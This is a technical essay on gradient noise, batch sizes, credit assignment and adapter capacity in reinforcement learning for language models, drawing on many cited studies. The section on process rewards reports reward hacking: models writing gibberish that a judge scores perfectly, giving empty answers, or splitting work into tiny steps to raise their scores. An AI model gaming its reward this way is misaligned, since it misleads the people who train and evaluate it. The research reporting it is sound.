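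Most text is less predictable. Let q(v) be the true frequency of token v at some point in a text and m(v) the model's probability for it. The update averages q − m, as shown earlier. Its variance comes only from which token the text happens to supply, and equals 1 − Σq². Therefore

ν = (1 − Σq²) / Σ(q − m)²

If the true frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the numerator is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, the denominator is 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.015, and the noise scale is about 41. With the less accurate probabilities used earlier, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is about 10. Halving the model's error quadruples the noise scale because the randomness of the text, which sets the numerator, stays the same while the squared error in the denominator falls to a quarter.

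The gradient of a nearly converged predictor can thus be noisier per sample than a policy gradient at a pass rate of 10%. But a sample in next-token prediction is one token, while a sample in reinforcement learning is a whole rollout, so a batch of 41 predictions uses 41 tokens and a batch of nine 10,000-token rollouts uses 90,000.

For longer rollouts without a baseline, the noise is at least (1 − p)/p. In the one-token task, all successes give the same update, but if a model can succeed in many ways, the updates from different successes also differ, which adds variance without changing the average.

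### How noise grows with rollout length

The earlier example of a model with two habits shows where the extra variance comes from. Each rollout moved both logits up or down by 0.25, but the average change was 0.125 for checking the result and zero for opening with "First".

Suppose a rollout contains n independent choices of this kind and only one of them affects success. The average squared length of the update is n × 0.0625, and the squared length of the average update is 0.0156. The noise scale is therefore

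ν = 4n − 1

It is 3 if checking is the only choice, 7 if the opening word is also a choice, and 3,999 if there are a thousand choices. In the last case, the 999 irrelevant choices add nearly all of the noise and none of the signal.

Wei and colleagues prove a more general limit for a rollout of T tokens with a reward between 0 and 1:

1. The rollout's gradient is the reward times the sum of T terms, one for each token's log-probability.
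2. Each term averages zero given the tokens before it. The product of two different tokens' terms therefore also averages zero, and the average squared length of the sum is the sum of the average squared lengths.
3. If no token's average squared length exceeds C, the total is at most CT. Multiplying by a reward between 0 and 1 cannot increase it.
4. Subtracting |G|² and dividing by it gives ν ≤ CT/|G|² − 1.

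The limit grows in proportion to the length T if neither C nor the size of the average gradient changes with T, and faster if longer tasks have a smaller average gradient. The proof covers a raw reward or a fixed baseline for each prompt, but not GRPO's group average or a loss averaged over rollouts of varying length.

The actual noise can grow much more slowly than the limit. A choice between two tokens at even odds contributes 0.25 to the average squared length, while one at odds of 99 to 1 contributes only about 0.01, and many of the tokens a language model writes have a probability close to 1. But Pernot and Retault (2026) prove in *Drowning in Routine* that the variance does grow in proportion to the number of turns an agent takes if, among other conditions, its choices remain uncertain on turns that do not affect the reward.

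Wei and colleagues measured the noise scale of GRPO with small networks on two simulated control tasks. When episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 for balancing a pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for HalfCheetah, a running robot. The intermediate measurements do not follow a straight line. The pendulum's noise scale had already reached 447 at 25 actions, although the overall increases, of 41 and 28 times, were fairly close to the 40-fold increase in length. The proportional limit is therefore of little use for predicting how noisy a particular task will be.

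### What baselines and critics remove

A baseline can reduce this noise without changing the average update. In a long rollout, most of the gradient comes from choices unrelated to success, so successes and failures have gradients of similar length, and the noise depends on the average squared multiplier. With raw rewards of 0 and 1 that average is p. With the pass rate as a baseline it is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

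The baseline removes 10% of the noise at a pass rate of 10%, and 90% at a pass rate of 90%. The benefit can be far larger when all rewards are positive and differ only slightly. At the start of training on the pendulum task with 5 actions, Wei and colleagues measured a noise scale of about 70,000 without a baseline and 10 with GRPO.

The one-token task is an exception. At a pass rate of 90%, adding a baseline raises its noise scale from 0.11 to at least 7, because the rare failures then cause large updates instead of none.

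GRPO gets its baseline by sampling several rollouts from each prompt, and this has a cost. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, separate the variance among rollouts on the same prompt, W, from the variance between the average gradients of different prompts, D. With B rollouts in total and m on each prompt,

variance of the batch gradient = (W + mD) / B

If D is a tenth of W, sampling eight rollouts per prompt gives 64% more gradient variance than sampling one per prompt, for the same total number of rollouts. In measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model, gradients were consistently noisier with eight rollouts per prompt than with one, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several subjects. Both cases used baselines computed in advance, so the comparison leaves out the resources needed to obtain a baseline some other way.

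One such way is to train a critic alongside the model, as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) does. PPO was the usual method for language models before GRPO. Choi and colleagues say the critic roughly doubles the memory and optimisation work, because it is often as large as the model itself. They instead use a linear formula that predicts the pass rate from the model's internal activations and needs only two rollouts per prompt.

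PPO can also use the critic's predictions in place of later events, which is called bootstrapping. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.4 before a passage and 0.6 after it, the passage can get an advantage of +0.2 whatever happens later in the rollout. This removes the noise from later tokens. But if the predictions are wrong, the average gradient points in the wrong direction, and increasing the batch size doesn't correct it.

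Wei and colleagues add this error to the earlier formula. If c is the cosine between a method's average gradient and the true one, then

cosine for a batch ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. With 100 rollouts, PPO's cosine is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. The cosines are equal at 1,500 rollouts, and with 10,000 they are 0.80 and 0.95. On the control tasks, where about two million simulated episodes gave a good estimate of the true gradient, the formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum.

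The same pattern appeared in training results. Wei and colleagues ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO at batches of 4 and 16 rollouts. At 1,024 rollouts and above, GRPO beat the PPO version that relied most on bootstrapping and tied with the other two. On command-line tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up. PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 rollouts, and all methods finished within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. That tie is weak evidence because it comes from one training run per method at the largest batch tested.

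The effect of rollout length was clearest on the pendulum. GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped PPO at 4 rollouts per update when each rollout had 5 actions, at 256 when it had 25, and at 65,536 when it had 200. On HalfCheetah with 200-action rollouts, the two versions of PPO that used less bootstrapping still led GRPO at 65,536 rollouts per update.

A critic therefore replaces some sampling with extra computation, which helps when rollouts are scarce. In the command-line tasks, a PPO run at 128 rollouts per update slightly outscored a GRPO run at 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Training the critic beforehand took about 50 more GPU-hours, which still left PPO's total at less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO reached the same scores as PPO with 18 to 29% less computation.

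### Prompts the model always or never solves

If the model never solves a prompt or always solves it, every reward equals the baseline and every advantage is zero, so no amount of averaging helps. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem begins well before the pass rate reaches either extreme, because the noise overwhelms the signal as the rate gets close.

A short derivation shows why. Let the baseline be the exact pass rate p. The average gradient of log-probability over successes has length |G|/p, and over failures it has length |G|/(1 − p), because the two must cancel when weighted by how often they occur. Multiplying by the advantages, 1 − p and −p, gives a minimum for the average squared length of an update:

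p(1 − p)² × |G|²/p² + (1 − p)p² × |G|²/(1 − p)²

Subtracting |G|² and dividing by it turns this into a minimum for the noise scale:

ν ≥ 1/(p(1 − p)) − 4

The minimum is 0 at a pass rate of 50%, about 7 at 10% or 90%, and about 97 at 1% or 99%. Zhang and colleagues give a similar result for pass rates p below 25% or above 75%, where the signal-to-noise ratio of N rollouts is at most 4Np(1 − p). The inequality above implies this limit.

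Such prompts are common. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts for each of 1,000 mathematics problems and found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved about 34% of them, and a 7-billion-parameter model about 26%. Some of these problems were probably solvable but very hard. A model with a 2% pass rate on a problem fails all 50 attempts 36% of the time. At the same pass rate, all eight rollouts in a GRPO group fail 85% of the time, which wastes every token in the group.

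Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this waste by first generating four to eight rollouts per prompt and continuing only if some pass and some fail. They report that training reached the same accuracy two to six times faster. A notice added to the preprint in September 2025 warns of an unspecified issue that may change its results, so the speed-ups are uncertain, but the derivation above does not depend on them.

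### Measured critical batch sizes

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size for pretraining directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, using the open 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models. They started several short runs from a saved checkpoint with increasingly large batches, multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the increase in batch size. They took as the critical batch size the largest batch whose loss after 2 billion tokens was still within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batches.

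The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. Both models followed a similar curve. The rise fits the one-token formula, in which the noise scale grows as the model's errors shrink. Merrill and colleagues started a new 1-billion-parameter run with small batches and doubled the batch size twice as the critical size grew. This run finished with a slightly lower loss than the original run after 43% fewer updates.

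But the noise scale predicted the critical batch size poorly. It was several orders of magnitude too low for both models, and for the larger one it also followed a different curve. Merrill and colleagues had already doubted the prediction because it assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in every direction, while language model training typically uses Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately.

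In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO. They used eight rollouts per prompt, varied the number of prompts per update from 64 to 4,096, and scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. From 64 to 1,024 prompts per update, accuracy after a given total number of rollouts was nearly the same. But reaching 77% on AIME took about 197,000 rollouts at 2,048 prompts per update, 60% more than the roughly 123,000 needed at 1,024.

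The length of the batch gradients also shows this limit. It falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size when noise dominates, a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes, and stays constant when the signal dominates. Li, Wang and colleagues measured a slope of −0.468 between 64 and 1,024 prompts, so the gradients at these batch sizes were still mostly noise. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied the length by 0.82, compared with 0.71 for pure noise.

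That last figure gives a rough estimate of the noise scale. The squared length of a batch gradient is proportional to 1 + ν/B, where ν is the noise scale and B is the batch size, so a ratio of 0.82 between the two largest batches implies a noise scale of about 3,700 prompts, or 30,000 rollouts. This predicts a slope of −0.46 for the smaller batches, close to the measured one. The estimate is fragile, though, because each batch size comes from a separate run with its own learning rate. The same calculation on the team's PPO runs gives a noise scale far too small to explain their slope of −0.471. In those runs, the learning curves aligned for batches of 256 to 2,048 rollouts and diverged at 4,096.

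Runs with 8 and 16 rollouts per prompt but the same total number of rollouts also learned at about the same rate. The extra noise that Choi and colleagues attribute to larger groups must have been small here. Keeping the old learning rate when the batch doubled from 128 to 256 prompts did much more harm, as the model then needed 67% more rollouts to reach the target.

The Tencent runs made one update per batch of fresh rollouts. Many developers split each batch and make several updates, because rollouts take a lot of compute to generate and this gets more use out of them. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 512 to 8,192 rollouts per batch and eight updates on each batch. The model learned more slowly per rollout with larger batches. The estimated critical batch size was about 9,000 rollouts at the lowest learning rate and about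 2,000 at a rate ten times higher.

*Two Clocks* attributes this decline to the square-root rule, under which a larger batch covers the same distance in fewer but longer steps, and longer steps lose more progress on a curved loss. Noise can't explain the decline, because each update averaged 60 to 2,000 times fewer rollouts than the measured noise scale. The noise scale was thus much larger than the critical batch size in this experiment, whereas it was much smaller in OLMo's pretraining, so a developer can't simply substitute one for the other.

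Even with one update per batch, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 20 to 45% more rollouts at a batch size of 4,096 than at 512. The Tencent team saw no such increase over a similar range. Part of the disagreement may be because the team compared the accuracy of its runs only about every 40,000 rollouts, a third of the number needed to reach the target, and so could have missed a difference of this size.

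### From batches to tokens

Multiplying these batch sizes by the length of a document, or by the longest rollout the run allowed, converts them to tokens.

| Training run | What the batch size marks | Batch | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo pretraining, Merrill and colleagues | critical size after the early rise | 4,096 documents | 17 million |
| GRPO on mathematics, Li, Wang and colleagues | largest batch with an unchanged learning curve | 8,192 rollouts | up to about 130 million |
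| GRPO on mathematics, *Two Clocks* | critical size at high and low learning rates | 2,000 to 9,000 rollouts | up to 6 to 28 million |
| GRPO on mathematics, Wei and colleagues | GRPO matches or beats every PPO version | 1,024 rollouts | up to 4 million |
| GRPO on command-line tasks, Wei and colleagues | GRPO draws level with PPO | 2,048 rollouts | up to about 130 million |

The figures for reinforcement learning are upper limits because most rollouts stop before the maximum length. If the Tencent rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens instead of the permitted 16,000, the figure in the second row would fall to about 33 million. For the command-line tasks, the limit also includes text the agent read, such as command output, which the policy gradient does not train on directly.

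The counts also include only the rollouts that the Tencent team kept for training. The team removed problems that the model always or never solved and favoured those with a pass rate near 50%. Without this selection, the model would need to generate more tokens for an equally clear gradient.

The rows also measure different things. Merrill and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.01 in loss, and the Tencent team judged accuracy curves against a band of one percentage point. *Two Clocks* defines the critical size as the batch size at which a run needs twice as many rollouts as it would with very small batches. The batch sizes from Wei and colleagues are not critical sizes, because GRPO can match PPO while its own gradients are still very noisy. The models, tasks and learning rates differ as well.

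Even so, the Tencent batch in the table contains at most eight times as many tokens as the OLMo batch, although it has 8,192 rewards and the OLMo batch has nearly 17 million observed tokens to predict. That is far less than the thousandfold difference one might expect from reinforcement learning's lower information per token. The noise scale compares a method's noise only with that method's own average gradient. Late in pretraining, the average gradient is small and the text is very varied, which raises the batch size needed despite the dense feedback.

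## Which tokens in a rollout earned the reward

Much of the noise in a policy gradient comes from tokens that did not affect the result. Training would need fewer rollouts if the algorithm could identify which tokens caused a success or failure. Researchers call the problem of identifying these tokens credit assignment.

One way to define a token's credit is by how much it changes the chance of success. Let V(t) be the probability that the model succeeds if it continues from the first t tokens of a rollout. The credit of token t is then

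V(t) − V(t − 1)

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. In one rollout it writes a false assumption, which lowers its chance to 20%. Later it corrects the assumption, which raises the chance to 90%, and then it writes the correct answer. These three moments have credits of −0.3, +0.7 and +0.1, and every other token has a credit of zero. The credits add up to 0.5, the reward minus the initial pass rate. GRPO instead gives 0.5 to every token (before it divides by the standard deviation), so it reinforces the false assumption as strongly as the correction.

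Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, complained to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the model gets only a single number after a minute of work. Training then applies that number to everything the model did along the way, including the wrong steps. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw".

The complaint is right about a single rollout, but averaging over many rollouts corrects part of the problem. If the false assumption leaves a 20% chance of success, training reinforces it in about 20 of every 100 rollouts that contain it and discourages it in the other 80. However, a reward for the final answer doesn't discourage a detour from which the model always recovers, because the detour's average credit is zero.

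### Twenty decisive tokens in ten thousand

Averaging can take a very large number of rollouts. Suppose a rollout has 10,000 tokens, each a choice between two equally likely options. At each of 20 tokens, choosing the better option raises the pass rate from 45% to 55%. The other 9,980 choices don't affect the pass rate. With a baseline of 0.5, every rollout moves every choice's logit up or down by 0.25, as in the earlier example of a model with two habits. The average change is 0.025 toward the better option for each of the 20 tokens and zero for the rest.

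The changes are all the same size and uncorrelated, so their variances add. The 9,980 irrelevant tokens therefore account for 99.8% of the update's variance, even though they contribute nothing to its average.

Over N rollouts from the same weights, the total for a decisive token grows in proportion to N, while the total for an irrelevant token grows only with the square root of N. The last two columns give the length of each group's combined change.

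| Rollouts | One decisive token | One irrelevant token | All 20 decisive tokens | All 9,980 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 25 | 1,120 | 2,500 |
| 50,000 | 1,250 | 56 | 5,590 | 5,590 |

After 10,000 rollouts each decisive token stands out clearly, but the irrelevant tokens still dominate the update because there are so many of them. The two groups balance at about 50,000 rollouts, which is the noise scale. That is 500 million generated tokens. If the algorithm knew which 20 tokens mattered and updated only those, the noise scale would be 99 rollouts, or about a million tokens. Not knowing makes the gradient 500 times more expensive. (A training run need not collect all these rollouts in one batch, since the noise in successive small updates also cancels.)

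The example is too optimistic because every rollout faces the same 10,000 choices. Real rollouts diverge after a few words, so averaging works only if the model's weights treat similar situations alike. The example is also too pessimistic, because real models are nearly certain about most of the tokens they write, and those tokens barely move the logits.

### Training on the uncertain fifth

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how uneven this certainty is. They had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of reasoning on AIME problems and computed the entropy of each prediction. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", where an argument can change direction. The most certain ones completed words or mathematical expressions.

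They then trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the gradient from only the 20% of tokens in each batch where the model was most uncertain. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 70.7% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6% when trained on all tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4%, compared with 61.4%, and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 54.2%, compared with 53.7%. The 8-billion-parameter model did much worse when trained on only the other 80% of tokens. The models trained on uncertain tokens also wrote longer answers, 61% longer for the 14-billion-parameter model, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning rather than a less noisy gradient.

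There is a theoretical reason why the certain tokens matter so little. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) uses a bound on how far a token's probabilities can shift, on average, once one knows whether the rollout succeeded:

I(token; reward | preceding text) ≤ H(token | preceding text)

A token with an entropy of 0.01 can therefore carry almost no credit. High entropy makes more credit possible but doesn't guarantee it, since an opening word can be highly uncertain and still have no effect on success. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most high-entropy tokens only varied the phrasing, and fewer than 10% served to plan the solution.

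*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes Wang and colleagues' result harder to interpret. Li, Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, but added a comparison with a random 20% of tokens. The average over four mathematics benchmarks was 34.39% with all tokens, 34.35% with only the high-entropy ones and 33.70% with the random selection. So at this model size, training on a fifth of the tokens lowers accuracy only slightly, even when they are chosen at random. Training on only the high-entropy tokens also gave the lowest score on AIME, 1.8% against 5.8% with all tokens, although AIME is where Wang and colleagues saw their largest gains. The two studies used different training problems and grading rules, and Li, Wu and colleagues did not test the larger models, where Wang and colleagues' gains were clearest.

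In the example with 20 decisive tokens, updating a random fifth of the tokens would multiply the noise scale by five. The small loss in practice suggests that updates from different tokens in a real rollout overlap a lot, or that final accuracy is not very sensitive to noise. But the selection has to cover the whole rollout. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) trained on only the first half of each rollout and got lower scores than full GRPO on most measures.

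Li, Wu and colleagues focused on attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text as it writes a token. Training only on the 20% of tokens with the most diffuse attention collapsed in five of eight runs, but the other three reached 12.3% on AIME, about twice the score with all tokens. Keeping every token and gradually shifting weight toward those with diffuse attention raised the four-benchmark average to 37.4%. So tokens do differ in what the model learns from them, but training on only the most useful ones may be unstable.

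### What reinforcement learning changes in the output

Another way to look for the decisive tokens is to compare a model before and after training, as the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba did in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). The team took text written by the trained model and computed, at each position, how far the model's next-token probabilities had moved from those of the base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The probabilities had hardly changed at more than 83% of positions after DAPO, and at more than 98% after SimpleRL, a form of GRPO that restrains updates more tightly. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed them at many more positions.

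The team then tested whether the few changed positions explain the gain in accuracy. One model wrote the answer, and the other supplied the next token wherever the two sets of probabilities differed by more than a threshold. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Training method | Tokens replaced | Replacements per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | base model's, by trained model's | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
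| SimpleRL | trained model's, by base model's | 29 (5.0%) | 26% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | base model's, by trained model's | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | trained model's, by base model's | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | under 8.5% |

A few dozen tokens were thus enough to add or remove the whole benefit of SimpleRL. At positions that had changed substantially, the trained model's top token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time after DAPO and more than 90% after SimpleRL.

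*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model reached 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain, when its token was replaced with the trained model's wherever their first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The trained model always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The word has no mathematical content, but it probably leads the base model into a more careful style of reasoning.

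These experiments show that a small number of token choices can redirect an answer, since everything the base model writes afterwards builds on them. With the borrowed tokens, its answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200. The experiments do not show that the training signal was equally concentrated. To find the important positions, the researchers had to run the trained model at every step, and that model had learned from updates on all its tokens.

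The changed positions also overlap with the uncertain ones, to a degree that depends on the training method. In a test on mathematical text, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and how much reinforcement learning changed its log-probability. The most uncertain 10% of tokens accounted for 70.3% of the total change. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a token that already has a probability of 0.999 can hardly become more likely. The Qwen team found that DAPO also overturned some predictions the base model had been confident about, while SimpleRL mostly changed uncertain ones.

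### Restarting from the middle of an answer

If credit is a difference between two chances of success, sampling can estimate it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for language models. It divides a rollout into reasoning steps, samples nine continuations from each point between steps, and uses the fraction that reach a correct answer as the value of that point. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. The model does not train on the extra rollouts.

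The measurements confirmed that most steps have little or no effect on the chance of success. They also showed that PPO's critic, which is supposed to predict these values, was doing badly. Given five possible next steps, the critic picked the best one about as often as chance for most of the training. (The better results for critics in the previous section come from later work with different training recipes.)

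VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer updates with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 2.8 times fewer with a 7-billion-parameter one. Each update took up to five times as long for the small model and twice as long for the large one, so the time needed to reach that accuracy fell by less, about 3-fold and 1.5-fold.

Those experiments used school and competition problems with fairly short solutions. The number of extra tokens needed to assign credit rises steeply with length. A 10,000-token rollout with 50 steps needs 450 extra continuations averaging about 5,000 tokens each, or 2.25 million tokens in total. Nine continuations per step also give only a rough estimate of each step's value. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error of one value is 17 percentage points, so a step that changes the chance of success by 10 points can't be distinguished from noise in a single rollout.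 The errors average out over many rollouts because the estimates are unbiased.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, cites software tasks that took agents about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens each. Restarting such a task halfway is harder than restarting a text-only one, because one has to restore the files and programs as well as the text. The survey also proves that the text alone may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent's action always matches a hidden coin flip, and the reward is always 1. The log doesn't record what the other action would have done on the same flip, so it is consistent with the action either helping or hurting.

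Other researchers have tried to get good value estimates without extra rollouts. According to *TPPO* (2026), VAPO adapted critic training to long chains of thought in 2025, and HL-Gauss PPO trained the critic as a classifier in 2026. SPPO instead went back to treating the whole answer as one action, to avoid unstable credit for individual tokens.

### Grading each step

A process reward model avoids the extra rollouts by reading a partial solution and scoring each step. Patel asked Karpathy why this approach had not taken over. Karpathy replied that a large model used as a judge always has weaknesses, and that a model trained against it with reinforcement learning will learn to exploit them. He described a run in which the reward suddenly became perfect because the model's solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge scored at 100%.

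DeepSeek's researchers abandoned process rewards early in their work on DeepSeek-R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises their report as saying that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They added that a process reward from a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning high scores without real success, and that retraining the reward model complicates the pipeline.

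Several experiments have reproduced the hacking. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising during training while the success rate peaked and then fell. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained against a reward model built from human labels learned to write empty or nonsensical answers. With a reward model built without labels, the hacking began much later, and the answers shrank to a single step.

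*Stop Summation* (2025) attributes part of the problem to adding up step scores. If each step scores between 0 and 1, adding harmless steps can raise a solution's total, and a high total can hide a fatal error. The paper's method, PURE, instead bases credit on the lowest-scoring step. The model still found ways to cheat, and the paper recommends combining the process reward with a check of the final answer. Even with this combination, a run with doubled process rewards collapsed after 365 updates.

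### Penalties that start at the first error

VPPO, the method in *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses the process reward model only to find the first wrong step in a failed rollout. This task has a definite answer, so researchers can test how well the model does it. Tokens before the error get a reward of 0.5, tokens from the error onward get 0, and tokens in a correct rollout get 1. VPPO then subtracts the group's average reward.

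Suppose a group has four rollouts, and every failed one is correct for the first 40% of its tokens. The table compares the resulting advantages with those of GRPO (without its division by the standard deviation).

| Rollouts that pass | VPPO, before the error | VPPO, from the error on | GRPO, whole failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.25 |
| 3 of 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.75 |

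When all four rollouts fail, GRPO provides no training signal, but VPPO still reinforces the good beginnings. When most pass, VPPO penalises even a correct beginning, though less than the tokens after it. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a version for more capable models that sets the penalty on correct beginnings to zero.

They also prove a theorem about sample size for a tree of reasoning steps, H levels deep, in which correct paths are rare. Ignoring logarithmic factors, standard policy optimisation needs at least about 2^H / H samples to learn a near-optimal policy from the final reward alone, but at most about H samples with the reward for good beginnings. At 20 levels, the two expressions come to about 52,000 and 20. In the simplest case, every step offers two options and only one path is right, so a model that guesses will find it on average once in 2^H attempts. If someone marks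 the first error, the model can get the first step right, then the second, and so on.

The measured gains are much smaller. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, VPPO scored 35.4% and GRPO 33.7% with Qwen3-4B-Base. With Qwen3-8B-Base the scores were 38.0% and 36.6%, and with the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, 44.8% and 42.9%. These models start with a reasonable pass rate on many problems, so they do much better than the blind guessing in the theorem. The error detector is also imperfect. On failed solutions with known errors, it found the exact step 63% of the time. It placed the error too late in 7% of cases, which would reward wrong steps.

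The models learned to hack even this narrow reward by splitting their work into many small steps, so that more of the text counted as correct before the first error. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the last stretch before the error.

Their evidence that failed rollouts contain useful work is mixed. In a sample of 3,000 failed rollouts, 88% had at least one correct step, and on average 34% of the steps came before the first error. On 8 of 30 AIME problems, the model failed all 32 attempts from scratch but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed attempt. But the model continued 32 times from each of up to 32 beginnings, so some of these successes may simply reflect the additional attempts, as many as 1,024 per problem.

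### Text tokens are uneven too

In next-token prediction, every token has its own target, so there is no reward to divide among them. But some tokens provide much more training signal than others. Suppose that in a passage of 100 tokens the model gives 50 of them a probability of 0.99, 40 a probability of 0.5 and 10 a probability of 0.01. The 10 least likely tokens account for 62% of the loss and the 50 most likely for less than 1%.

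*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) observed such a split in models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of specialist text. The loss on predictable tokens soon fell close to zero, so they provided little further training signal. After many passes, performance declined, mainly because the loss on unpredictable tokens began to rise. The method therefore masks some of the predictable tokens during training and keeps all the others.

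But a token can have a high loss even when there is little to learn from it. The digits of strangers' phone numbers in the earlier example keep a high loss however long training lasts. Training on each digit raises its logit and lowers those of the other nine, and over many numbers these changes cancel. Like irrelevant choices in a rollout, these digits add noise but no signal.

The useful tokens in a text are those where the model's probabilities are wrong in a way that more examples can correct. Neither next-token prediction nor GRPO identifies the useful tokens in advance, but in next-token prediction the rest of the text doesn't determine the direction of their updates. If one word always follows a certain phrase, every occurrence makes that word more probable, however unpredictable the rest of the text is. In the GRPO example with 20 decisive tokens, the update to each one favours the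 better option in only 55% of rollouts, because the other 19 and luck also affect the score.

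## How much capacity each signal needs and how far it changes the model

A model has to store what it learns in its weights. If reinforcement learning supplies at most one bit per rollout, a small set of trainable parameters should be enough to store everything the model learns from it, while next-token prediction on the same number of tokens should need far more parameters. Researchers can test this by limiting how many parameters training may change.

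### Rank as a limit on capacity

LoRA imposes such a limit. A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter:

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column, with 8,192 numbers between them. The row computes one weighted sum of the input's entries, and the column adds that multiple of one vector to the output. A rank-1 adapter therefore lets a layer respond to one new feature of its input in one new way, and a rank-r adapter allows r such pairs.

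Thinking Machines trained adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, tuning the learning rate separately for each. In supervised fine-tuning on two large collections of example answers, the loss of the high-rank adapters followed the same curve as that of full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Low-rank adapters followed this curve at first but then learned more slowly, as one would expect of an adapter that is running out of capacity. The slowdown began sooner at lower ranks.

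In reinforcement learning, the adapter's rank made no visible difference. On the math datasets MATH and GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy with a rank-1 adapter as with full fine-tuning. On DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset, Qwen3-8B-Base learned at nearly the same pace at every rank. With both an adapter and full fine-tuning, its answers grew longer and began to include backtracking and self-checks.

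The arithmetic fits both results. As calculated earlier, the MATH run supplied at most 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. Thinking Machines cites an earlier finding that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give this adapter room for 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the supply. Memorising ordinary training text takes roughly 1 bit per token, so the same adapter would be full after about 6 million tokens of it. (A model can learn something useful from text without memorising it, so the real requirement is lower.)

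But a rank-1 adapter has too much spare capacity to test whether the bit count is right. It would still have been enough if the rewards had carried ten times the predicted maximum number of bits. A more precise test would need a smaller adapter or a signal that carries more information.

Gernitis's comparison of different rewards, described earlier, also covered adapter ranks from 1 to 256. He expected the denser rewards to need higher ranks, but they did not. With a reward for the final answer, rank 1 scored 55.0% and full fine-tuning scored 55.3%. With a teacher's score on every token, the results were 42.7% and 42.0%, and with a score for each step they were 46.7% and 48.3%. The last pair are peak scores, because all the runs with step rewards later collapsed. He concludes that how training proceeds, not the information in the reward, determines how large an adapter has to be.

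That may be true, but his runs were probably too short to show it. Each run had 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, so a teacher scoring every token would give fewer than 2.5 million scores, many of them close to zero. A rank-1 adapter for his 1.7-billion-parameter model, the smallest he used, has about a million parameters, or room for 2 million bits, so even this densest reward would barely have filled it.

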